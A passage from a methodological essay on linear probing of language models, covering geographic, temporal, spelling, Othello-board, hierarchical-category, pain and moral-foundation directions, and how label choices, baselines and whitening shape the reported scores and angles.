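For year of death, the formula gives 0.06 for GloVe, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.12 for Llama, almost exactly what Barenholtz found. The low correlations within centuries are therefore not evidence that the models encode only the century. For latitude, the formula gives 0.19, 0.34 and 0.48, well above the observed 0.06, 0.20 and 0.35. The probes do seem to rely on country membership more than they would if the models encoded latitude with uniform noise.

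Even so, the activations contain more detail than these probes extract. Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country, which accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of their variance. A new probe trained on the remainder had an R² of only 0.01, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude.

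The original probe probably missed this detail because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so fitting it does little to reduce squared error. Once country membership is removed, little besides this detail is left to fit. The same procedure raised the correlation within centuries only from 0.12 to 0.13.

Gurnee and Tegmark's high scores for US places also show that a model can contain geographic detail within a country. But states could play the same role there as countries do on the world map, and the probes failed on New York City.

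The value of η² also depends on how finely the researcher divides the items. Splitting groups into smaller ones can never lower it, and it would be 1 if every place were its own group. The test set has 273 country labels, so the 96% comes partly from having many small groups and doesn't show that the model organises places by country.

### An atlas or a globe?

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets for a linear probe because the Earth is round. Two places in Fiji at longitudes 179 and −179 degrees are about 210 kilometres apart, but their longitudes differ by 358 degrees. A degree of longitude is also 111 kilometres at the equator but 56 at the latitude of Oslo, so the same error in degrees can mean very different distances.

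Three-dimensional coordinates avoid both problems. For latitude *φ* and longitude *λ*, on a globe with a radius of 1, they are

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

The two Fijian places now have almost the same three numbers.

jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a LessWrong post, trained a linear probe to predict these coordinates from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The places came from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, and the activations came from the last token of the name, 70% of the way through the model. The post leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't say which country they were in. The average distance between true and predicted positions, in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres), with results based on a held-out 20% of the places. This is roughly the distance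 from Paris to Berlin.

The post concludes that language models contain a good linear representation of a globe. But it doesn't show that a globe fits better than an atlas, because it gives no error in miles for a latitude and longitude probe on the same places. It also removes places whose country the model can't identify, which leaves exactly the places where country membership is most useful to a probe.

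If each country has its own direction in the model, a probe can multiply that direction by the country's latitude and longitude, or equally well by its *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates on a globe. It could recover any other number attached to a country in the same way, such as its telephone code. A good fit to both kinds of coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the model contains either a flat map or a globe.

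Chen and colleagues trained location probes to minimise geographic distance instead of errors in latitude and longitude, and the probes had low error on held-out cities. They took this as a sign that the models represent the geometry of the world and not just two numbers per city, but country membership could produce a low error here too.

A stronger test would move whole countries, giving every place in France a position in Peru, every place in Peru a position in Japan, and so on, while keeping the arrangement of places within each country. The probe should do about as well on this scrambled world as on the real one if it uses only country membership, and much worse if it uses a map of any shape.

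Researchers can also score only the order of the items. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the main directions of variation in the activations, rank correlation rose much faster than R² as they added directions. They infer that the model represents the order in a few prominent directions, and that the probe needs more directions to convert that order into degrees or years. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) order texts by date without training a probe. They subtract the vectors of late texts from those of early ones, then rank other texts by their position along the resulting direction. Ranking avoids dividing time into fixed classes, but it doesn't work for attributes without an order, such as an object's material.

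### Letters as classes or as numbers

A researcher can treat a word's first letter as one of 26 classes or as a number from 1 for A to 26 for Z. The number is easy to predict if the model has a separate direction for each letter, because the probe can multiply the A direction by 1, the B direction by 2 and so on. A high R² therefore wouldn't show that the model represents alphabetical order. To test for that, they could shuffle the numbers among the letters and retrain the probe. If the score stays the same, the probe is using the letters' identities rather than their order.

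The reverse is also possible. Suppose that the model has only one direction for spelling, along which A is at 1, B at 2 and so on. A linear classifier can still identify each letter from the position *x* on that line by giving letter number *k* the score

$$kx - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2$$

The number closest to *x* always gets the highest score. Without noise, either way of coding the letters can work for either kind of representation.

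With noise, the choice between the two codings can change which probe scores higher. The table compares two invented probes, assuming all 26 letters are equally common as first letters.

| Invented probe | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Usually close in the alphabet (errors have a standard deviation of two letters) | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise a random wrong letter | 0.90 | 0.79 |

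The second probe is clearly better at spelling, but the first has the higher R². For the first letter of "cat", D and W are equally wrong, but predicting D gives a higher R² because D is next to C. Giving credit for closeness makes sense for latitude, where a prediction one degree off is nearly right. Accuracy suits letters better, so a fair comparison with latitude has to convert latitude into classes rather than letters into numbers.

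### Black and white, or mine and the opponent's

Together, two studies showed that linear probes recover the discs on an Othello board from Othello-GPT poorly when the discs are labelled black and white, but almost perfectly when they are labelled "mine" and "theirs". In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer model, to predict legal moves, then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

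Li and colleagues' best linear probe was wrong for 20.4% of board squares, only modestly better than a probe on an untrained network (26.7%). Their best nonlinear probe was wrong for 1.7%. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move. The table gives the paper's error rates, each at the best layer.

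| Probe | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

To see why the labels matter, let *m* be +1 for my disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is then the product of the two, with +1 for black and −1 for white:

| Player to move | Owner | *t* | *m* | Colour, *t* × *m* |
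|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent's | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Mine | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent's | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t* along separate directions. A linear probe for colour needs a weighted sum *am* + *bt* + *d* that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. In the two black rows, the sums are *a* + *b* + *d* and −*a* − *b* + *d*. They add up to 2*d*, so *d* must be positive. The sums in the two white rows also add up to 2*d*, so *d* must be negative. No weights can meet both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can compute the product *mt*.

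This also explains why the linear probe did better than guessing. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 23.5% of squares, between the two papers' error rates for linear colour probes.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the new directions. They changed the owner of a disc by adding a probe direction to the activations, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the change and 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated method. But a good linear fit doesn't guarantee that the model uses the directions. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a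 one-layer Othello model also represents the board linearly but, unlike a four-layer model, doesn't use that representation to choose its moves.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are sensible labels, because the model predicts moves for both sides under the same rules. Nanda and colleagues warn that choosing labels that seem natural to people risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto the model. In their example, a neuron that encodes the square of a distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation, would look nonlinear to a researcher probing for distance but linear to one probing for its square.

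Some relabellings leave a probe's score unchanged. If a linear probe can predict a person's birth year, another can predict their age in 2000 equally well, because the age is 2000 minus the birth year. A probe for distance from the equator can score differently from one for latitude, because the distance is the same at 40 degrees north and 40 degrees south and so is not a linear function of latitude. The conversion from RGB to CIELAB is also nonlinear, so Xu and Chung's R² of about 0.60 for RGB might have been higher or lower in CIELAB.

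A researcher who tries enough labels may find one that fits by chance, or one so complicated that the labelling rule computes what the model is supposed to compute. The Othello result is convincing because the new labels follow a simple rule, the probe worked on 1,000 held-out games, and the interventions changed the model's moves as predicted.

### Comparing scores for different attributes

Readers can compare a probe's scores for colour, latitude and spelling only if the study reports how the researcher defined the labels. For a classifier, the most useful addition is the full confusion table, which gives the number of items for each combination of true and predicted class. With this table, unlike a single accuracy figure, readers can calculate the majority-class baseline and kappa, and merge classes to see how many errors were near misses.

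For a numerical target, a study should report η² for obvious groups such as countries, the R² from predicting each group's mean, and the correlation within groups. As the century results show, the within-group correlation should be accompanied by a benchmark for the probe's overall error. Barenholtz also recommends reporting results for static embeddings on the same items, and saying whether the language model's advantage is finer sorting of the same kind or a different kind of structure.

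Studies should also report the exact form of the target, the result for at least one reasonable alternative, and every set of labels the researchers tried, including those that failed. These details matter as much as the model, layer, token and number of items, because any of them can change the score.

Researchers can also make the attributes more comparable before training the probes. In the invented example, they could divide places into eleven bands of latitude whose shares match those of the eleven colours (20%, 16%, 15% and so on). They would then train the same kind of classifier on equal numbers of places and objects, and choose the layer and token in the same way. Always choosing the largest class would give an accuracy of 0.20 for both attributes. If colour still had the lower accuracy, the number and sizes of the classes could not explain it, though disagreement about the objects'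 colours could.

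## Do the shapes found among categories come from the model or from the categories chosen?

A linear classifier's weights form a direction in the space of activations, and the angle between the directions for two categories may show whether the model encodes them similarly. But this angle also depends on the researcher's choices, such as which words represent each category.

The simplest category direction is a difference between two averages. To get one for mammals, a researcher averages the activations for mammal words and subtracts the average for a contrast set, the examples that serve as the comparison:

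$$d_{\text{mammal}} = \bar{h}_{\text{mammals}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The usual measure of the angle between two directions is its cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Two random directions in a plane are equally likely to form any angle, but in a space with many dimensions they are usually close to perpendicular. In *n* dimensions, the cosine between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. For the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, the standard deviation is 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs are between 87.5 and 92.5 degrees apart. Finding two category directions at nearly a right angle is therefore weak evidence of structure in the model. A cosine of 0.2 is far larger than chance would produce, even though the angle is still 78 degrees.

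### Right angles in a hierarchy

The most detailed claim about such angles comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Suppose that adding a vector for "animal" to a model's final activation makes animal words more likely as the next token. If the vector represents only that concept, adding it shouldn't change the odds of a mammal word relative to a bird word. From this requirement, Park and colleagues prove that

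$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \left(\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}\right)$$

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a perpendicular part for what distinguishes mammals from other animals. The vectors for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles form the corners of a shape (a polytope) whose edges are perpendicular to the animal vector.

These theorems concern ideal vectors, which a real model may not have. To test the theorems, Park and colleagues used categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They kept 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They got largely similar results in LLaMA-3-8B.

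The paper studied the output vocabulary's unembedding vectors rather than middle-layer activations. Each token has one fixed unembedding vector, which the model compares with its final activation to predict the next token. The paper leaves the geometry of the internal layers open, so its results are not directly comparable with probes for latitude or colour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines this question in intermediate layers and for names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player.

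Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues transform each token's vector *γ*(*y*) by whitening:

$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y) - E[\gamma]\right)$$

Park and colleagues whiten the vectors before measuring angles, which means subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Their theoretical reason is that concepts a writer can vary independently, such as a text's language and a person's sex, should be perpendicular. Whitening changes the angles, but the model's predictions stay the same if the final activation is changed to match. Without the rescaling, the predicted right angles disappeared, so they are partly a result of how the angles are measured.

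Each category's vector is computed with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which takes the average of the category's word vectors and gives less weight to directions in which they differ from one another. Park and colleagues fitted the category vectors on 70% of the words and projected the held-out words onto them, scaled so that a perfect member of the category would score 1. Held-out members scored close to 1 on average, and random words close to 0. When the token vectors were shuffled among the words, held-out members also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the model's vectors for the words in most WordNet categories have something in common.

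They also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation. The log-odds of animal words relative to plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while those of reptile words relative to mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the standard deviation of the second change was 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds for a single pair by more than three. The test is also less independent than it seems, because the change in log-odds depends only on the added direction and the two tokens' vectors, whatever the text, so it is another measurement of the same geometry.

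### The same shapes from random words

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the tests with categories that should not have this geometry. One set was emotions, such as joy and sadness. Another had five categories of unrelated words, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", according to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier post by the same group. They also tried the animal categories with random, untrained token vectors. They found similar right angles and corners in these tests and concluded that such results are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions.

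Part of their explanation is that whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make every pair exactly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six letters in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If the token vectors are perpendicular and have a length of 1, and a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, then

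$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{lant}} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0, so the invented hierarchy has exactly the predicted right angle. The critique adds the members' vectors, which breaks this relation, but averaging them fits Park and colleagues' definition. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so its angles can only be close to 90 degrees.

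The corners are weak evidence too, because any three points that aren't on a line form a triangle, and any four that aren't in a plane form a tetrahedron. How tightly the words gather at the corners and how far apart the corners are could distinguish real categories. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got corners, but they were closer to the centre than the corners for animals.

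### The reply

Park's team replied in a comment under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The team accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones, which are also in the published paper.

One baseline replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine that should be 0 is then far from 0. The reply presents this as evidence that the right angles are not just an effect of high dimensions, but high dimensions would produce the same result. If the child's vector and the random parent's vector are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the parent's vector from the child's gives a vector whose cosine with the parent's is −0.71. The baseline therefore shows only that the right angle requires some connection between parent and child, which could be just a shared list of words.

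Shuffling the vectors tests that possibility, because it gives every word a random vector but leaves all the mammal words in the animal category. The right angles remained, so including one word list in another is enough to produce them. Park and colleagues derive this in an appendix, using much the same algebra as the blegg example.

They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 with the real ones. A rough calculation with simple averages gives −0.24 for random vectors if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many, so the shuffled result is about what partial overlap should produce. The real vectors probably don't show this effect because the words in a category share a common part,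 which the average recovers from any large sample.

This control counters the claim that random categories behave just like real ones. It gives less support for the right angle, because if animal words share one part and mammal words share another, those two parts would be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space anyway.

The similarity between sibling categories is better evidence that the geometry comes from the model. Mammals and birds share few if any words, yet their vectors should be similar if both contain the animal vector. Park and colleagues found that vectors were more similar when their categories were closer together in WordNet. Shuffling removed the similarity between siblings but not the similarity between parents and children. The word lists alone therefore can't explain the similarity between siblings, which comes from the model's vectors.

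*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that Word2Vec's static vectors, which are learned without a transformer, also separate WordNet categories from coarse to fine. It derives this separation from how often words occur near each other. The paper describes the hierarchical geometry in language models as real and robust, but argues that it need not come from exactly perpendicular directions.

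### Are joy and sadness opposites?

Golechha and colleagues also object that the vectors for joy and sadness should point in opposite directions, since the emotions are opposites, but are nearly perpendicular in the critics' plots. According to the reply, those plots did not include an estimated joy vector. When Park's team estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22.

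Whether joy and sadness look like opposites depends on which average is subtracted from their vectors. Whitening subtracts the average of the whole vocabulary, and joy and sadness words both differ from that average by being about emotions, so a positive cosine between them makes sense. Subtracting the average of all the emotion words instead would remove much of what the two have in common. If six emotions were equally far from one another, every pair would then have a cosine of −0.2.

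An equilateral triangle shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the average activations for sentences about pain, sentences about fear and neutral sentences are at its three corners. Pain is then no closer to fear than to neutral. The fear direction runs from the neutral corner to the fear corner, and the pain direction depends on the contrast set:

| Contrast set for pain | Angle with the fear direction | Cosine |
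|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | 60° | 0.5 |
| Half neutral, half fear | 90° | 0 |
| Fear sentences | 120° | −0.5 |

The activations are the same in all three rows. The cosine of 0.5 in the first row arises only because both directions start from the same neutral corner. This row is the easiest to misread, because a cosine of 0.5 in thousands of dimensions looks like strong evidence of a connection.

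### How specific is the pain direction?

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue and colleagues, 2026), a real example of this problem, extracted a "pain direction" from each of 25 language models. According to Barenholtz, the main dataset had 200 sentences in ten groups of 20. Five groups described kinds of pain, such as physical and social pain. The other five were controls: fear, negative emotion, bad states of the world, neutral situations and painless bodily sensations. The paper calculated the pain direction by subtracting the average of all the controls from the average of the pain sentences, after removing the controls' main directions of variation.

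The original evidence that this direction was specific to pain, and not to distress in general, was its low cosine with the directions for fear and negative emotion. But subtracting the controls also subtracts some fear and negative emotion, so low values are partly built in. In the second version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues therefore tried other baselines:

| How they built the directions | Cosine with fear | Cosine with negative emotion |
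|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Same neutral baseline for all directions | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Same pooled controls for all directions | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The measured angle between pain and fear depends on the baseline, and none of these values is the true one. With the neutral baseline, the cosine reflects how pain and fear both differ from neutral sentences. The pooled controls remove much of this shared part and leave mostly what is distinctive about each. A direction built with the pooled controls can still help tell pain sentences from those controls, but its low cosine with fear doesn't show that pain and fear are unrelated in the model.

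The value of 0.58 is also weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because three equally distant groups would give 0.5. The value of 0.77 for negative emotion is well above that. The 0.5 figure is only a rough benchmark, since real groups need not be equally far apart.

Barenholtz found the same pattern in averaged static word vectors with all three methods, although the language models showed more overlap between pain and sadness (up to 0.38) than the static vectors did (0.10 to 0.19). Most of the pattern therefore requires only sentences about pain, fear and negative emotion that use related words, not a language model.

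### Six kinds of moral concern

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the angles between separately trained probes and varied the contrast set. The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each category had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. For each category, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 of the pairs at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B and used the probe's weights as the category's direction.

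Every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, though on only 16 test sentences. The accuracies are therefore of little use for working out how the categories relate to each other. The mean cosine between the six directions was 0.26 at layer 7. A mean near 1 would suggest that the probes had all found one general moral direction, and a mean near 0 would suggest that they had found six unrelated ones.

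To interpret that number, Reblitz-Richardson built directions for six non-moral concepts in two ways:

| Concepts | Contrast set | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral categories | Matched neutral sentences for each category | 0.26 |
| Sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number, topic | Matched neutral sentences for each concept | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One neutral set shared by all | 0.53 |

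Non-moral concepts with almost nothing in common appear strongly related when they share a neutral set. Their similarity of 0.53 is close to the 0.5 from the triangle and twice the value for the moral categories. With matched sentences, the method doesn't create this similarity, so the moral directions do seem to share something real.

The moral categories may have something other than morality in common. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the moral sentences are also emotionally charged, but did not control for this. The non-moral categories may also be a weak comparison, because tense and topic have no obvious reason to be related, whereas care and fairness are both moral concerns. Six related non-moral categories, such as six kinds of sport, might have just as much in common.

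The result also depends on the method used to find the directions. With the same sentences at layer 0, the mean cosine was 0.22 for directions taken from the probes' weights and 0.41 for directions taken from differences between averages. The two methods' directions for a single category had a cosine of about 0.7, so they were similar but far from identical.

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people together, will form another. Clustering the directions did not produce these groups at any layer. But there are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, and even a perfect match would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

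Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the activations of the moral sentences in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, without using the category labels. The clusters barely matched the six categories. Their adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, was at most 0.032. So although a trained probe can easily find the six categories, they are not the main way the activations vary.

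### What should a direction be called?

If a direction represents the moral category of care, sentences from another source should give roughly the same direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, an independent collection of short scenarios, using five scenarios per category and computing directions as differences between averages. In OLMo-2 7B, directions for the same category from the two datasets had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different categories within the original dataset were more alike, with a mean cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer.

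The directions for two different categories in the same dataset were more alike than the directions for the same category in two datasets. The shared neutral baseline probably explains part of this, and having only five scenarios per category makes the directions noisy. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines as evidence that the directions reflect the model, and even 0.07 is more than four times the standard deviation expected by chance. But this doesn't show that the common part is specific to care. Testing that would also require comparing care in one dataset with, for example, loyalty in the other.

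The maps that Hernandez and colleagues computed from a model's derivatives (LREs) may also capture something other than the relations they are named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map that captured only the relation between capital cities and their countries should fail on foods. The study found that the maps extract broad properties that recur across relations, such as "country of X", which covers both the country of a capital city and the country of a food.

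They could also compress a collection of these maps heavily with little loss of accuracy, as one would expect if many maps contain the same few properties. The maps worked on new relations only when these were close in meaning to the original ones.

The choice of fruits matters when comparing the maps for their inside and outside colours. Each map had a faithfulness of only about 0.3, and Christ and colleagues found that this stayed about the same when they swapped the maps. This suggests that both maps extract a general fruit colour, although many fruits have similar colours inside and out, and for these a swap would succeed even if each map were specific to the inside or the outside. Fruits whose two colours differ, such as watermelons, would be a better test.

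A direction's name is a hypothesis about what it represents, and the examples used to find the direction can't confirm the name on their own. A direction that separates bananas and lemons from strawberries and cherries might represent the difference between yellow and red, but it might instead represent whether people peel the fruit. If it also separates canaries from fire engines, "colour" becomes a much more plausible name.
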